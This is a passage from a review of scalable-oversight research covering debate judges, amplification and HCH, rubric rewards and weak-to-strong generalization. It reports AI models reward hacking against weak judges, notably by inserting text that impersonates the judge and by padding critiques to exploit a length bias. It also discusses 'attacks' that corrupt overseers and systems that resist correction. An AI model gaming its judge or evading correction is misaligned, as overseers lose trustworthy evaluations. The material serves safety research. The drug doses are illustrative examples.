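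The most confident judges in this experiment were right less than half the time, unlike those in Carro and colleagues' study. A developer would need to check that confident judges are more accurate on the questions at hand before weighting votes by confidence.

### AI judges as stand-ins for people

Researchers often use a weak AI model as the judge because it is cheaper than hiring people and its ability is easier to vary. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) used such a judge to test when a critic helps. A strong model solved a programming or logic problem, a second copy acted as critic and said whether it agreed, and a weaker model judged whether the solution was correct. For comparison, the judge also saw solutions defended only by the copy that wrote them. The judge could see the whole problem in both cases.

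The critic helped in three of five pairs of models. It raised a score that gives equal weight to correct and incorrect solutions by between 7 and 16 points, mostly because the judge stopped approving wrong solutions. In the other two pairs it made no difference. Elasky and colleagues found that two conditions separated the groups:

- The critic was better than the judge at telling correct solutions from incorrect ones.
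- The judge checked the critic's objections instead of just repeating them.

In the three successful pairs, the judge did its own checking in 78 to 100 percent of the correct verdicts that the researchers reviewed. In one of the unsuccessful pairs, this share was 67 to 82 percent without a critic and 16 to 31 percent with one. That judge could solve 59 percent of the programming problems alone, while a judge in a successful pair could solve 65 percent, so the two judges differed much more in checking than in ability. But both conditions failed in the same two pairs, so the experiment can't show which mattered more, and five pairs are a small sample.

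This suggests that human judges need care as well as knowledge. If one AI recommends 800 mg of gabapentin and a critic says the calculation omits the factor for women, a careful layperson will look for that factor on the label, while a careless one will side with whichever AI sounds more certain. A developer can test how careful judges are by planting false objections and counting how many they accept.

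The critic's first statement produced almost all the benefit, and further rounds didn't change the results. When judges have little time, a developer could therefore show them one answer and one independent critique instead of a full debate. Elasky and colleagues tested only problems whose answers a program could check, so longer debates may still help with other questions.

These experiments all used models that hadn't been trained to win over the judge. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a model to do so in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*. The model learned to solve mathematics problems, with a weaker model's verdicts as its only measure of success. Without a critic, it soon learned to win approval for wrong answers, for example by inserting text that impersonated the judge. When the model also learned to criticize its own solutions, the judge's verdicts stayed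 accurate for much longer. The model's peak accuracy on new problems was 72.6 percent without a critic, 74.7 percent with one, and 77.3 percent when trained on the correct answers.

Kenton and colleagues then weakened the judge by preventing it from reasoning before its verdict and limiting the verdict to fifty words. The system learned to fool this judge faster than the stronger one. Adding a third turn, in which the solution's author replied to the critic, recovered part of the lost accuracy, bringing the system close to the accuracy it had reached with the stronger judge and no reply. The extra turn had not helped with the stronger judge. These results are the best evidence so far that a protocol can compensate for a weaker judge during training.

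The critic also learned to exploit the judge. In early runs it wrote longer and longer critiques, which the judge favoured, until it won almost every time. The researchers solved this by limiting critiques to 150 words, but the limit also prevents a critic from fully explaining a subtle error. They think debate training without such limits will probably teach models to exploit the judge. A preference for long arguments is one of the biases that Liu and colleagues tested in people, so human judges may need similar protection.

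A judge who is skilled enough to oversee one model may not be skilled enough to oversee its successor. *Scaling laws for scalable oversight* (Engels, Baek and colleagues, 2025) measured how the success of oversight depends on the gap in ability between overseer and system in four games, including debate and a game in which the overseer looks for hidden flaws in code. It expressed the gap in Elo points, which come from the chess rating system, where a player rated 400 points lower can expect to win about one game in eleven. According to Elasky and colleagues, debate had the highest success rate of the four at the same gap, but success rates in all four games fell as the overseen system became stronger.

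AI judges are imperfect substitutes for people. They did worse than people in Khan and colleagues' debates about hidden stories, but much better in Carro and colleagues' debates about scientific facts, which the AI judges probably already knew. The debates that Liu and colleagues selected with AI judges also swayed people, so a developer preparing an experiment could use AI judges to find risky debates to show human judges.

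### The results side by side

Gains in the table are in percentage points, and guessing would be right half the time wherever judges chose between two answers.

| Study | Judges | Debaters | Hidden from judges | Baseline | Gain with debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parrish and colleagues (2022) | People | People | Part of the text | No debate | None that was significant |
| Michael and colleagues | 19 people, mostly experienced debaters | The same people | The story | 74% with consultancy | 10 |
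| Khan and colleagues | 21 trained and selected people | GPT-4-Turbo | The story | 60% unaided, 78% with consultancy | 28 over unaided, 10 over consultancy |
| Khan and colleagues | AI models | GPT-4-Turbo | The story | 48% unaided, 54% with consultancy | 28 over unaided, 22 over consultancy |
| Kenton and colleagues (2024) | Four AI models | Gemini Pro 1.5 | A text | Judge alone | Positive for three judges, none for the weakest |
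| Kenton and colleagues (2024) | Four AI models | Gemini Pro 1.5 | Nothing | Judge alone | Positive for one judge, unclear for one, negative for two |
| Carro and colleagues | 92 crowd workers | Claude Opus 4.5 | Nothing | 41% before the debate | 16 |
| Carro and colleagues | 72 juries of three, weighted votes | Claude Opus 4.5 | Nothing | 46% before the debate | 19 |
| Carro and colleagues | Five leading AI models | Claude Opus 4.5 | Nothing | 85% to 93% before the debate | Between −6 and 6 |
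| Liu and colleagues | 369 crowd workers | AI models | The story | 50% by guessing | About 2 |
| Elasky and colleagues | Five weaker AI models | Stronger AI models | Nothing | Solution defended by its author | 7 to 16 for three judges, none for two |
| Kenton and colleagues (2026) | Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | A model similar to Gemini 2.5 Flash | Nothing | 73% for a system trained without a critic | 2 in the system's own accuracy |

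Human judges were right 84 and 88 percent of the time in the two studies that let debaters present verified quotations, and 58 and 52 percent of the time in the two studies where judges had to take the debaters' word. This fits the theory, in which a debate should end on something the judge can check. In a debate about a drug dose, for example, the debaters should be able to show the judge the relevant line of the label.

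But the studies with verified quotations also had judges who were experienced debaters or had been trained and selected, while the other two used crowd workers who each judged one debate. The questions differed too. So a developer can't count on 84 percent when using verified quotations with untrained crowd workers, or champion debaters without evidence.

### An experiment that varies the judges' skill

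None of these experiments was designed to compare human judges with different measured levels of skill on the same debates. Liu and colleagues relied on people's self-reports, and Carro and colleagues compared people with different beliefs. The experiments that deliberately varied the judge's ability used AI models as judges.

A developer could show the same debates about drug doses to laypeople, nurses and kidney specialists. Everyone should give a verdict before and after reading the debate, because a specialist may already know the answer. The developer could also test beforehand how careful each person is and how well they follow an argument, to see whether either predicts accuracy within each group. To measure the effect of practice, the developer could train a random half of each group on debates with known answers.

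Some of the debates should depend on a line on the label, such as the factor for women, and others on whether the formula applies to the patient at all. Laypeople may match specialists on the first kind and do much worse on the second. If so, the developer needs specialists only for the second kind, provided that someone can recognize those debates in advance.

Such an experiment needs about 300 independent verdicts from each group of judges to detect a difference between 70 percent and 80 percent accuracy. It needs more if each person judges several debates, because one person's verdicts tend to resemble each other.

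The developer should then train the debaters against the verdicts of one group and repeat the test with new debates. In the studies with human judges, the AI debaters had not been trained on those judges' verdicts. Wen and colleagues found that people misjudged a model's answers more often after it had been trained on human approval. Judges who do well against untrained debaters could also make more mistakes once the debaters are trained on their verdicts.

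## How much skill amplification needs from the people who split up tasks

In amplification, a person splits a hard question into easier ones for assistants, whereas in a debate, AI systems narrow the question down and a judge settles what is left. The easiest questions may need almost no skill to answer, but someone has to know how to split the hard ones. Depending on the design, either everyone in the system needs this skill or only a few experts who write instructions for the rest do.

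### How amplification works

The AI researcher Paul Christiano proposed amplification as a way to train AI systems on questions that people can't judge unaided. It runs in rounds:

1. A person receives a question and splits it into subquestions.
2. Copies of the current AI model answer the subquestions.
3. The person combines these answers into an answer to the original question.
4. The developer trains a new model to give the combined answer directly, a step known as distillation.
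5. The new model takes over as the assistant, and the person moves on to harder questions.

HCH, short for "humans consulting HCH", is an idealized version of amplification without the training. A person answers questions with the help of copies of themselves, who can consult further copies, without limit. HCH describes what amplification could achieve with unlimited computing power, so if it would give bad answers because the person splits questions badly, better training won't help.

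Ought is a research organization that tested such schemes on people. In its paper *A taxonomy of approaches to capability amplification*, each person has 15 minutes per question. Someone working out 351 × 5019 might ask one copy for 300 × 5019 and another for 51 × 5019, then add the results. Nobody has to see all the material either. Someone summarizing a book might read the first few sentences and pass on a link to the rest without opening it.

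### Three pictures of the person inside

William Saunders, a researcher at Ought, described three ways to imagine the person in HCH. One is an ordinary worker hired through a crowdsourcing platform who gets a question in plain language, thinks briefly and splits it using common sense. The hope is that a well-meaning person who reasons in familiar ways and writes messages others can read will make the whole system safe.

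Saunders next describes a system that runs without a person. A team of AI safety researchers first writes a table of 100 million possible questions, with the right subquestions for each and some simple code for combining the answers. The system then looks up every step in this table. At ten minutes per entry, writing the table would take about 8,000 working years.

In the last scenario, the team writes a manual on how to split questions and tests it on people similar to the hired worker. The worker then studies and applies the manual, and the team checks the output. Saunders compares this to translation. People can learn to translate any ten-word English sentence into German, even though nobody could write down the translations of all of them.

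| Picture | Who works out how to split questions | What the hired worker needs |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary worker | The worker | Good judgment about every question that comes up |
| Lookup table | The safety team, in advance | No worker |
| Worker with a manual | Mostly the safety team | Care, and the ability to learn and apply the manual |

Saunders thinks that using ordinary workers isn't enough to show that the system is safe, because a large system of well-meaning people could still hand control to an unsafe process by accident. He thinks the team could prevent this with careful design, but leaves open how much is necessary. Wei Dai objected that amplification had attracted some people because researchers wouldn't have to foresee and solve every problem themselves, and that the table and the manual give up this advantage. Saunders partly agreed. A worker with a manual can at least understand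 a question that contains a typo, whereas a table fails unless the team has added the misspelled version.

In the drug dose example, an ordinary worker would have to think to ask whether the patient's kidney function is stable. A kidney specialist could write a manual instructing the worker to ask this every time. The worker would then need no medical training, but the specialist would have to foresee the problem, as when writing a rubric.

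### How errors spread through a tree of questions

Suppose that a person splits a question into three, their assistants split each of those into three, and so on for five levels. That makes 1 + 3 + 9 + 27 + 81 = 121 questions, or about 30 hours of work at 15 minutes each. If people get 1 percent of the questions wrong, independently, the chance that all 121 answers are right is

0.99¹²¹ = 0.30

Majority voting helps a lot. A majority of three independent people is wrong only 0.03 percent of the time, so the chance that all 121 majorities are right is 0.9997¹²¹, or about 96 percent.

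| Levels | Questions | All right, one person each | All right, majority of three | All right, majority of five |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 40 | 67% | 99% | over 99.9% |
| 5 | 121 | 30% | 96% | 99.9% |
| 6 | 364 | 3% | 90% | 99.6% |
| 7 | 1,093 | under 0.01% | 72% | 98.9% |

Christiano calls this reliability amplification, which means combining several fairly reliable agents into a more reliable group. The figures are pessimistic in one respect, since a mistake far down the tree may not matter, or the person above may notice it. But Ought points out that if the person who receives the original question gets it wrong, the overall answer will be wrong however well everyone else does. Voting is also harder to apply to splitting a question, because three sensible people may split it in three different ways.

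Voting helps less when the voters make the same mistakes. Suppose a tenth of the errors are shared, so that everyone gets the same 0.1 percent of questions wrong. With three votes per question, the chance that a tree of 121 questions has no errors falls from 96 to 86 percent, and no number of votes can raise it above 89 percent. If all the errors are shared, voting leaves the chance at 30 percent. Shared errors are likely in amplification because the assistants are copies of one model, and in HCH they are copies of one person. Workers who follow the same manual will also share its mistakes.

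### Inputs that corrupt the person

The shared mistake that worries Christiano most is giving in to what he calls an attack, a message that turns a helpful person against the people they are supposed to help. An attack could be a clever argument for sabotaging the project, for example. If ten copies of a person read the same argument, all ten may give in, and they may pass it on to others. Security amplification is Christiano's term for building a group that is harder to attack than any of its members.

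His proposed defence is to limit what each person can see. *Understanding Iterated Distillation and Amplification*, also by Saunders, compares overseers with and without this limit. A high-bandwidth overseer has between 15 minutes and a day for each task and can read as much as time allows. A low-bandwidth overseer sees only inputs from a limited set and passes everything else on unread.

The defence rests on the hope that people can break every question into pieces simpler than the simplest attack:

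1. Some questions are too simple to break down further. Call the highest complexity among them k₀.
2. Call the complexity of the simplest attack on a person kₐ, and suppose that kₐ is greater than k₀.
3. The group splits any question at least as complex as kₐ until all the pieces are below kₐ. No single person then sees anything complex enough to contain an attack.
4. An attack on the group therefore has to be more complex than an attack on one person. Building groups out of groups raises the bar further.

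Christiano imagines picking questions at random in many different ways, and counts a question as more complex the less likely it is to come up. Half of the time, he would take another random question and pick one of its N subquestions. The probability of a subquestion is then at least 1/(2N) of the combined probability of all the questions it could have come from. The subquestion is therefore simpler than the original question if the original's probability is less than 1/(2N) of that total.

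If each question is split into 16 subquestions, someone who sees only one subquestion must have less than a 1 in 32 chance of guessing which question it came from. "Is this patient's kidney function stable?" passes easily, because it could belong to thousands of medical questions. A subquestion that repeats the woman's age, weight, creatinine and proposed dose probably doesn't. Christiano expects someone to find a better definition of complexity, but under this one, the person splitting up a question would have to remove context with every split.

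Christiano feels fairly safe in relying on 10⁸ random queries not to contain an attack on a careful, well-briefed person, and quite unsafe with numbers like 10³⁰. He doesn't know at what point between those numbers attacks would begin to appear. Testing 10³⁰ queries one by one is impossible, but 10⁸ is small enough to test. Someone who tries a new query every 30 seconds gets through about 200,000 in a working year, so ten people would get through 2 million. Christiano suspects that people who look for attacks deliberately would find them 10 to 1,000 times as often as random sampling would, which would make those 2 million queries equivalent to between 20 million and 2 billion random ones.

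Under these limits, an overseer has very little to read. Saunders calculates that sets of 10⁸ to 10³⁰ inputs correspond to roughly 10 to 38 words of ordinary English, or 6 to 24 pixels of a simple greyscale image. He also notes that a team could replace a low-bandwidth overseer with a table of their responses to every possible input, so the overseer can't do any job that such a table couldn't. Almost all the skill must therefore come from whoever works out how to split tasks into such small pieces, which Saunders says they would have to do before training starts. With high bandwidth, a very competent overseer could solve some of the hard problems as they came up.

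### Harmful splits made of harmless questions

Even if nobody in the group sees an attack, the group as a whole can do harm. In Christiano's example, someone handling a user's request asks "What does the user want?", gets a description of the user's values, and then asks "What behavior is best according to those values?" Both questions look innocent, but the description is only a guess, and the person asking the second question treats it as final. A capable system could then pursue the guess at the user's expense, and might even treat the user's attempts to correct it as an obstacle.

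In a later discussion, Christiano suggested asking instead what to do given one's best guess about the user's values, which leaves room to check with the user. An ordinary worker could easily miss this difference of a few words. Christiano concedes that the person must not only be sensible but also understand what kinds of optimization lead a system to escape correction. He expects this to require theoretical progress that nobody has made yet.

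A worker might split "What dose should this patient get?" into "What is her creatinine clearance?" and "What dose does the drug label give for that clearance?" Assistants could answer both questions correctly for the 25-year-old whose kidneys have stopped working, and the combined answer would still be dangerous. Voting on the two answers would not reveal the question the worker left out.

### Skills that people can't split up

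Wei Dai doubts that people can split up everything they know how to do. A good translator has learned from many examples how to translate a sentence, but can't fully explain the skill. If several people each see only a few words, none of them can use that knowledge. Christiano accepts that the translation would get worse. After enough splitting, the system might not know French at all and could only recommend a dictionary.

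Christiano thinks this may be acceptable. The system could learn to use outside sources, including human translators, without having their skill built in. He cares more about universality, meaning that a large enough group of such limited people could become arbitrarily capable without getting stuck. He also believes people can split up more skills than it seems. He tried a game in which two debaters argue about what a picture shows. One might say it is a cat because it has pointy ears, then defend that claim by describing the lines around the ears, and so on until the dispute concerns a single pixel, which the judge can look at. He found that the honest debater could win quite easily, and he expects that amplification can identify pictures by following the same steps in reverse.

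Wei Dai's more serious worry is that understanding a request and being helpful may be like translation, in that people rely on a sense of what others mean and want that they can't put into words. A worker who sees only fragments would take ambiguous requests too literally without noticing. Outside experts don't fully solve this, because an attack could corrupt them too if the system shows them large pieces of a task, and they can't use what they know if the pieces are small.

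Christiano has since described a less demanding role for the person who splits up tasks. He says that in practice they would work within a process that includes coaching, monitoring and discussion of difficult cases, much as contractors do today. They would make few value judgments and wouldn't need to be especially creative or wise, because their job would be to help build a process that responds appropriately to evidence. This lowers the skill required of the individual worker but not of the coaches. It also doesn't answer Wei Dai's objection, because a coach can't teach knowledge that nobody can put into words.

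Medicine probably contains such knowledge. A specialist may sense that a patient's results don't fit together before being able to say why. A manual may not capture this, so a developer has to test whether people who follow it catch the same cases.

### Ought's experiments with human teams

Ought tested people on two kinds of divided work. From September to November 2018, 103 volunteer programmers worked in relay on problems from Project Euler, a collection of mathematical programming puzzles. Each programmer spent ten minutes on a problem, using a shared document for notes and the code so far, then handed the work to someone new.

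The players started 40 problems and solved four. They spent 48 hours in total, an average of 72 minutes per problem, whereas one player working alone would have needed 20 to 90 minutes. Many relays were short, and only 25 problems had more than five players. The longest relay, with 41 players, failed, probably because of a mistake in one line of code that nobody found in ten minutes.

One participant recalled ten-page documents that took the whole turn to read. Players made progress when an earlier player had left a clear next step that made sense by itself, such as writing a fast test for prime numbers. Amplification depends on the skill of leaving such steps, which most players had little chance to practise. The researchers conclude only that relay is probably less efficient for inexperienced players. Relay also differs from HCH because players worked one after another instead of answering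 separate subquestions.

The other experiment came closer to a tree. Ought (2020) tested whether people can evaluate an argument when each of them sees only one step. Ought's staff read film reviews by Roger Ebert and wrote a true or false claim about each one. They supported the claim with subclaims, and the subclaims with quotations. A second person added quotations that undermined the argument. At least four participants then judged each step in isolation, with a few hundred characters of text. An argument passed only if all its steps did.

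The analysis covered 2,722 judgments on 49 claims, 24 of them true. Participants who saw only the claim couldn't tell true from false. With the full arguments, the method passed 10 of the 24 true claims and one of the 25 false ones, so it classified 69 percent of the claims correctly. The researchers had chosen the rules for combining judgments after seeing the data, and other rules gave between 55 and 67 percent. Participants often disagreed widely about the same step. Arguments with subclaims did not clearly do better than those with only quotations, so the experiment doesn't show that more splitting helps.

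Both the judges and the people who built the arguments made mistakes. Under one set of rules, nine false claims passed, and in eight of these cases the judges had overlooked missing evidence. One claim said that a reviewer was glad a film's political message had spread around the world despite a ban in China. The subclaims mentioned the film's politics and the reviewer's excitement that it was spreading. Judges didn't notice that the reviewer was excited about the film's artistic view of history, not its politics. Twelve true claims failed, and mistakes in building the arguments contributed substantially to eight of these failures. The people who built the arguments worked for Ought and understood the purpose of the experiment, so ordinary workers might have made more mistakes.

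### Wentworth's critique and the replies

The alignment researcher John Wentworth considers these results predictable. In an essay he describes as deliberately one-sided, he compares HCH to an infinite bureaucracy and argues that people are bad at splitting up intellectual work. Companies struggle with it despite having strong reasons to do it well. He expects a business owner who knows the law to write a better contract than a business owner and a lawyer who each know only their own field. Some work does divide well, such as production on an assembly line. But a plan that depends on splitting every problem fails if a single essential problem can't be split.

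Wei Dai, despite his own doubts about HCH, replied that real organizations have problems largely because their members have different interests. Copies of one helpful person wouldn't compete for credit or promotion, and they could put far more effort into coordination than any company can. Wentworth answered that he had seen plenty of coordination problems in start-ups of about 20 people who mostly shared the same goals. He added that a persuasive but wrong answer could travel up the tree even if everyone means well, because people tend to pass on whatever persuades them.

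Rohin Shah, another alignment researcher, predicted before the relays began that ten minutes would be too short for the harder problems. He would have been more optimistic about 30-minute turns. If reading the notes takes six minutes, a ten-minute turn leaves 40 percent for progress, and a 30-minute turn leaves 80 percent. Shah also argued that elaborate preparation is worthwhile for an AI system, because a developer can train one model and use it in every position, whereas a company has to train every employee in its procedures.

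Wentworth accepted that last argument, but replied that if amplification depends on a well-designed procedure, proposals should make the procedure central and researchers should prioritize testing it on people. Ought's volunteers mostly had to invent their own methods, so their failure is evidence against amplification with ordinary workers. Neither experiment tested workers who follow a manual that experts have refined over many trials, so the failure is much weaker evidence against amplification with such workers.

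### Tests with AI workers

Recent experiments with AI models in place of human workers suggest that a good split can greatly reduce the skill needed to carry out each piece. Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025), in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, used the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle in which the player moves a stack of disks between pegs, one disk at a time. With 20 disks, it takes just over a million moves. A separate call to a small language model chose each move, and the system kept asking until one answer was k votes ahead of every other. If a model is right with probability p and there is only one competing wrong answer, the chance of choosing the right move is

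1 / (1 + ((1 − p) / p)^k)

If each of the model's answers has a 99 percent chance of being correct, accepting an answer once it leads by three votes gives about a 34 percent chance of making every move correctly, and requiring a lead of four raises this to 99 percent. The system completed the puzzle without a mistake. It also discarded badly formatted answers, since these often came from confused reasoning that voting might not correct. But the researchers divided the puzzle into steps themselves, and finding a good division automatically remains an open problem. The method also requires the model's most likely answer to be the right one at every step.

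Other papers report similar results. *SCOPE* (2026) describes a method that turns written policies into simple yes-or-no checks, and reports that accuracy then depends much less on which model carries them out. An automatic search found the checks, so people may not always have to split up tasks themselves, at least where a developer can score the results. *Decompose, Don't Expand* (2026) tested nine models, from a very small one to a leading one. Once someone had split up the tasks and ordinary code had taken over the parts with fixed rules, all nine models scored the same on the pieces. Stronger models still did better on the one task that didn't split.

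*Attention Tax, Handoff Tax* (2026) describes the drawbacks of splitting tasks in a simple model. A single worker becomes less reliable as material piles up, while a team loses something at every handover. The team does better on long tasks only if the overload it avoids would do more harm in total than a handover does. If one worker can handle all the material without overload, splitting the task has no advantage.

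Training on combined answers can't make up for unreliable pieces. *Compositional Self-Improvement* (Shin, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested a procedure that resembles amplification. A small model learned to navigate one room of a maze. The researchers joined its routes through several rooms, trained the model on the longer routes, and repeated this for 12 rounds, up to 13 rooms. A model that started with 99.4 percent accuracy on single rooms ended with 80.9 percent on the larger mazes, while one that started with 79.9 percent ended with 19.4 percent. A gap like this is expected because errors compound. A route made of 13 separate rooms is entirely right about 92 percent of the time with the better model and 5 percent with the weaker one.

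Shin and colleagues also found failures that perfect workers couldn't have prevented. They split long additions into blocks and joined the sums. For 1160 + 2245, the block sums are 11 + 22 = 33 and 60 + 45 = 105, which join to make 33105 instead of 3405. Training on such answers eventually made the model worse. Leaving out the sums that carried a digit between blocks restored progress, but someone had to know that carrying was the problem. In another task, the model had to find the longest run of one symbol in a string. The method could never produce a correct example with a run much longer than those in the pieces, and the model didn't learn to recognize such runs by itself.

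Splitting a question into subquestions can lose the question's purpose, as a test with human workers shows. In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, a model split questions that were difficult for it, people answered the subquestions on which it had low confidence, and the model combined the answers. People's accuracy rose by 10 points on factual searches, 25 on long texts and 18 on very difficult exam questions, although some of these figures rest on fewer than 20 questions. Accuracy didn't improve on three tests of whether an AI was being deceptive. Shi and colleagues explain that the subquestions were about the topic of a conversation, not whether the assistant was behaving suspiciously. They consider it an open question which tasks people can usefully split and how to keep the original aim when they do.

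That matters especially for overseers, because spotting deception is one of the main things developers want from them. It also suggests a way to measure how much skill the splitting takes. A developer could ask laypeople, nurses and kidney specialists to write instructions for splitting questions about drug doses, then have the same AI model carry out every set. Any consistent difference in the results would come from the people who wrote the instructions. The test should include patients to whom the usual formula doesn't apply, and the developer should check the answers to the subquestions separately. If these are all correct and the recommended dose is still wrong, better workers won't help, and the developer needs someone more skilled to write the instructions.

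## Getting by with few experts, or with none who can judge the whole task

Written instructions for splitting up tasks let a few experts guide many workers. Experts can also write down a standard for a model to apply. Overseers can judge only the problems they understand, in the hope that the system generalizes to harder ones. Specialists can each judge the part of a question in their own field. For some mathematics and software, a computer can check the result. Each of these methods reduces the number of judgments experts make, but someone still has to find out whether it worked.

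### Experts write the standard and a model applies it

A rubric lets an expert grade many answers without reading them. Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, trained a small language model this way. Each question came with its own list of criteria. The model wrote 16 answers to a question, and a second model checked them against the list. In the simplest version, an answer's score was

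score = total weight of the criteria it meets / total weight of all criteria

Essential criteria had a weight of 1, important ones 0.7, optional ones 0.3, and those for avoiding a known pitfall 0.9. One experiment used about 3,500 medical questions, and a single pass through them produced some 56,000 graded answers.

Suppose a kidney specialist writes a rubric for the 80-year-old woman who needs gabapentin. One criterion could be "The answer recommends a total of 200 to 700 mg a day, taken once a day." A model needs no medical knowledge to check this, and an answer that meets it will almost certainly give a dose in the label's range. Another criterion could be "The answer takes the patient's kidney function into account." The answer that recommended 800 mg a day meets this one, because it sets out the formula and reduces the dose. A system in training could learn to meet it by adding a sentence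 about kidneys, whatever dose it recommends.

The same specialist could write either criterion. To write the good one, they have to imagine how a wrong answer might satisfy the wording, which is a different skill from recognizing a wrong answer. The good criterion also fits only one patient. Gunjal and colleagues found that a fixed list of general criteria, such as "contains correct information", worked worse than criteria written for each question.

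One of their published rubrics shows how a bad answer can earn points. The question is how much sodium bicarbonate to give a patient with dangerously acidic blood. The standard formula gives 780 milliequivalents, but the reference answer recommends only about 150 in the first four hours because rapid correction can cause harm. An answer that recommended all 780 at once could still earn about a third of the points by applying the formula and using the patient's data correctly. Training would favour a safer answer if the system wrote one, but if all 16 answers recommended the full dose, it would favour the one that explained it best.

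The researchers compared several ways of grading on 1,000 conversations from HealthBench, OpenAI's medical test:

| What the grading model used in training | Trained system's score |
|---|---|
| Its own overall rating from 1 to 10 | 23.9% |
| A rating based on comparison with a reference answer | 31.7% |
| Rubrics written by a model without a reference answer | 32.0% |
| Rubrics written by people | 34.8% |
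| Rubrics written by a model from a reference answer | 35.9% |

Model-written rubrics did about as well as human ones if the model had a good answer to work from, so expert knowledge seems to matter more than who turns it into criteria. But Gunjal and colleagues found that removing the list of pitfalls from model-written rubrics made no difference to the score. They suspect that models are bad at predicting which mistakes matter, and that this takes human intuition and subject expertise. The scores may also overstate the benefit of rubrics, because the same model graded the answers in training and in the test, and a system that had learned to produce what that grader rated highly would have done well on both. On graduate-level science questions, which had an answer key, training with rubrics improved accuracy by up to 7 percent relative to training with simple ratings.

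### How well model graders match physicians

Once experts have written a rubric, a developer needs to know whether the grading model applies it as the experts would. Researchers test this by comparing the model's verdicts with the physicians' verdicts in HealthBench. They measure agreement with macro F1, which runs from 0 to 1 and gives "met" and "not met" verdicts equal weight. A grader that always chose "met" would agree with the physicians about 77 percent of the time, but its macro F1 would be only about 0.44.

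HealthBench's original result for the model GPT-4.1 was 0.709, according to Borgohain and Mariathas. *Does the Citation Matter?* (2026) repeated the test on 3,000 cases and got 0.707. *MeditronFO* (2026) reports 0.698 for a newer open model, Gemma 4 31B, and 0.672 for the physicians compared with one another. Since physicians split on more than a fifth of the cases, no grader could match all of them. On these criteria, a model can stand in for a second physician.

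The comparison covers only the 34 criteria that many conversations share. When *Does the Citation Matter?* used HealthBench's rubrics to grade Google's AI summaries of medical information, 85 percent of the criteria were specific to one conversation. Experts in an earlier study agreed almost perfectly on narrow questions, so specific criteria may be easier to apply, but these physician verdicts don't test that. *MeditronFO* also found that Gemma was more lenient than GPT-4.1 on the specific criteria and stricter on the shared ones, so a developer can't make the two graders' scores comparable by adding a constant to one set. Agreement on ordinary answers doesn't show how a grader would treat answers from a system that had trained against it.

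Rubrics can also help when a task has a correct answer. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026), a survey of rubric methods, points out that checking only the final answer rewards a system that reached it by bad reasoning. The survey describes rubrics for mathematics that penalize such reasoning, and a study in which combining automatic checks with rubrics worked better than using either alone.

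### Training from written principles

Developers can also write one set of principles for all questions and have a model judge answers by them. Anthropic calls its principles for the Claude models a constitution. The January 2026 version mostly explains the reasons for the behaviour Anthropic wants, but it includes firm rules for some high-stakes matters. Developers need to think clearly about values and foresee where principles will conflict to write such a document, but they don't need expertise in subjects such as medicine.

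The document therefore can't supply that knowledge either. A principle that medical answers should be accurate doesn't give the grading model the factor of 0.85. If the system and its grader have both learned the formula without it, the grader will approve the wrong dose. Principles are better suited to questions such as whether to tell the patient that a dose is uncertain.

### Training on problems people can judge

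Overseers who can't judge the hardest problems can still provide training data on easier ones, or imperfect judgments on hard ones. In 2023 Burns and colleagues at OpenAI tested whether a strong AI model could learn from a supervisor weaker than itself, which they called weak-to-strong generalization. A small model took the place of the human overseer. *Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) describes the procedure:

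1. Train a small model on correct answers. This is the weak supervisor.
2. Have it label new examples, and train a large model, the student, on these labels, mistakes included.
3. Train another copy of the large model on correct answers, to see how well it could have done.

The result is the share of the possible improvement that the student achieves:

gap recovered = (student − supervisor) / (large model trained on correct answers − supervisor)

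If the supervisor is 70 percent accurate, the student 90 percent, and the copy trained on correct answers 95 percent, the student has recovered 80 percent of the gap between the supervisor and that copy. It still makes twice as many mistakes as the copy.

A student model can outperform its supervisor because it has already learned a lot in earlier training. The supervisor's labels may only need to show it which task to do. It may also not pick up the supervisor's random errors, though it can learn the systematic ones along with the task.

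In Burns and colleagues' language tasks, GPT-4 typically recovered about half of the gap when it learned from a GPT-2-level model, and nearly 80 percent when the training also encouraged confidence in its own predictions. But the student recovered only about a tenth when predicting which chatbot answers people prefer. Reward models are trained to make this prediction, so this result is the most relevant to developers who train on human judgments.

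Hase and colleagues (2024) studied easy-to-hard generalization, in which a model is trained on correctly labeled questions that are easier than the ones that matter. Training on easy questions, such as school science, usually gave 70 to 100 percent of the improvement from training on hard ones. This suggests that a developer may do better with reliable labels for easy problems than with unreliable labels for hard ones.

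More recent experiments show where the approach fails. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization under Distribution Shifts* (2025) tested students on images that researchers had corrupted in 19 ways, which made them differ from the supervisor's original training data. For 11 of the 19 kinds of corruption, the student was less accurate than its supervisor, so the gap recovered was below zero. An overseer who judges unfamiliar kinds of problems is in a similar position to those supervisors.

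The size of the gap in ability matters too. In *Contrastive Weak-to-strong Generalization* (2025), a model with 7 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside it) improved more with a supervisor of the same size than with one of 1.5 billion. If people resemble the smaller supervisor, their labels will help less as the systems they oversee become more capable. However, a small model's mistakes differ from a person's, so none of these percentages measures how much a system would recover with human overseers. A system trained on large amounts of human writing might imitate human mistakes especially easily.

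For drug doses, a developer could train on patients whose dose a nurse can confirm from the drug's label, and hope that the system also handles difficult cases. Suppose all these patients have stable kidney function. A system that has learned "use the formula" and one that has learned "use the formula if kidney function is stable" then give the same answer to every training question, so training doesn't favour the safer rule even if all the training answers are correct. The two systems differ only on patients like the 25-year-old whose kidneys have stopped working, and a specialist has to supply the correct answer for her.

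This approach therefore uses experts for testing rather than training. A developer might need them for a few hundred hard cases instead of many thousands. If nobody can answer the hard cases, the developer can only test whether the system's performance drops as problems get harder, up to the hardest that people can still judge.

### Specialists who each rule out one option

Some questions cross so many fields that no expert can answer them, although each expert can answer a small part. Yin, Ishida and Sugiyama (2025), in *Towards Scalable Oversight via Partitioned Human Supervision*, propose a way to use this partial knowledge. In their example, a cardiologist can say that a patient's illness is not a heart disease without knowing what it is. They call this kind of answer, which rules out an option, a complementary label.

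Suppose that a patient has chest pain and an AI system must choose between four causes: the heart, the lungs, the stomach or the muscles. The procedure is:

1. Assign each option to a specialist in that field.
2. For each question, pick one of the four specialists at random.
3. Ask only whether the specialist's own option is correct.
4. Record a yes as an ordinary label, which gives the answer, and a no as a "not this option" label.

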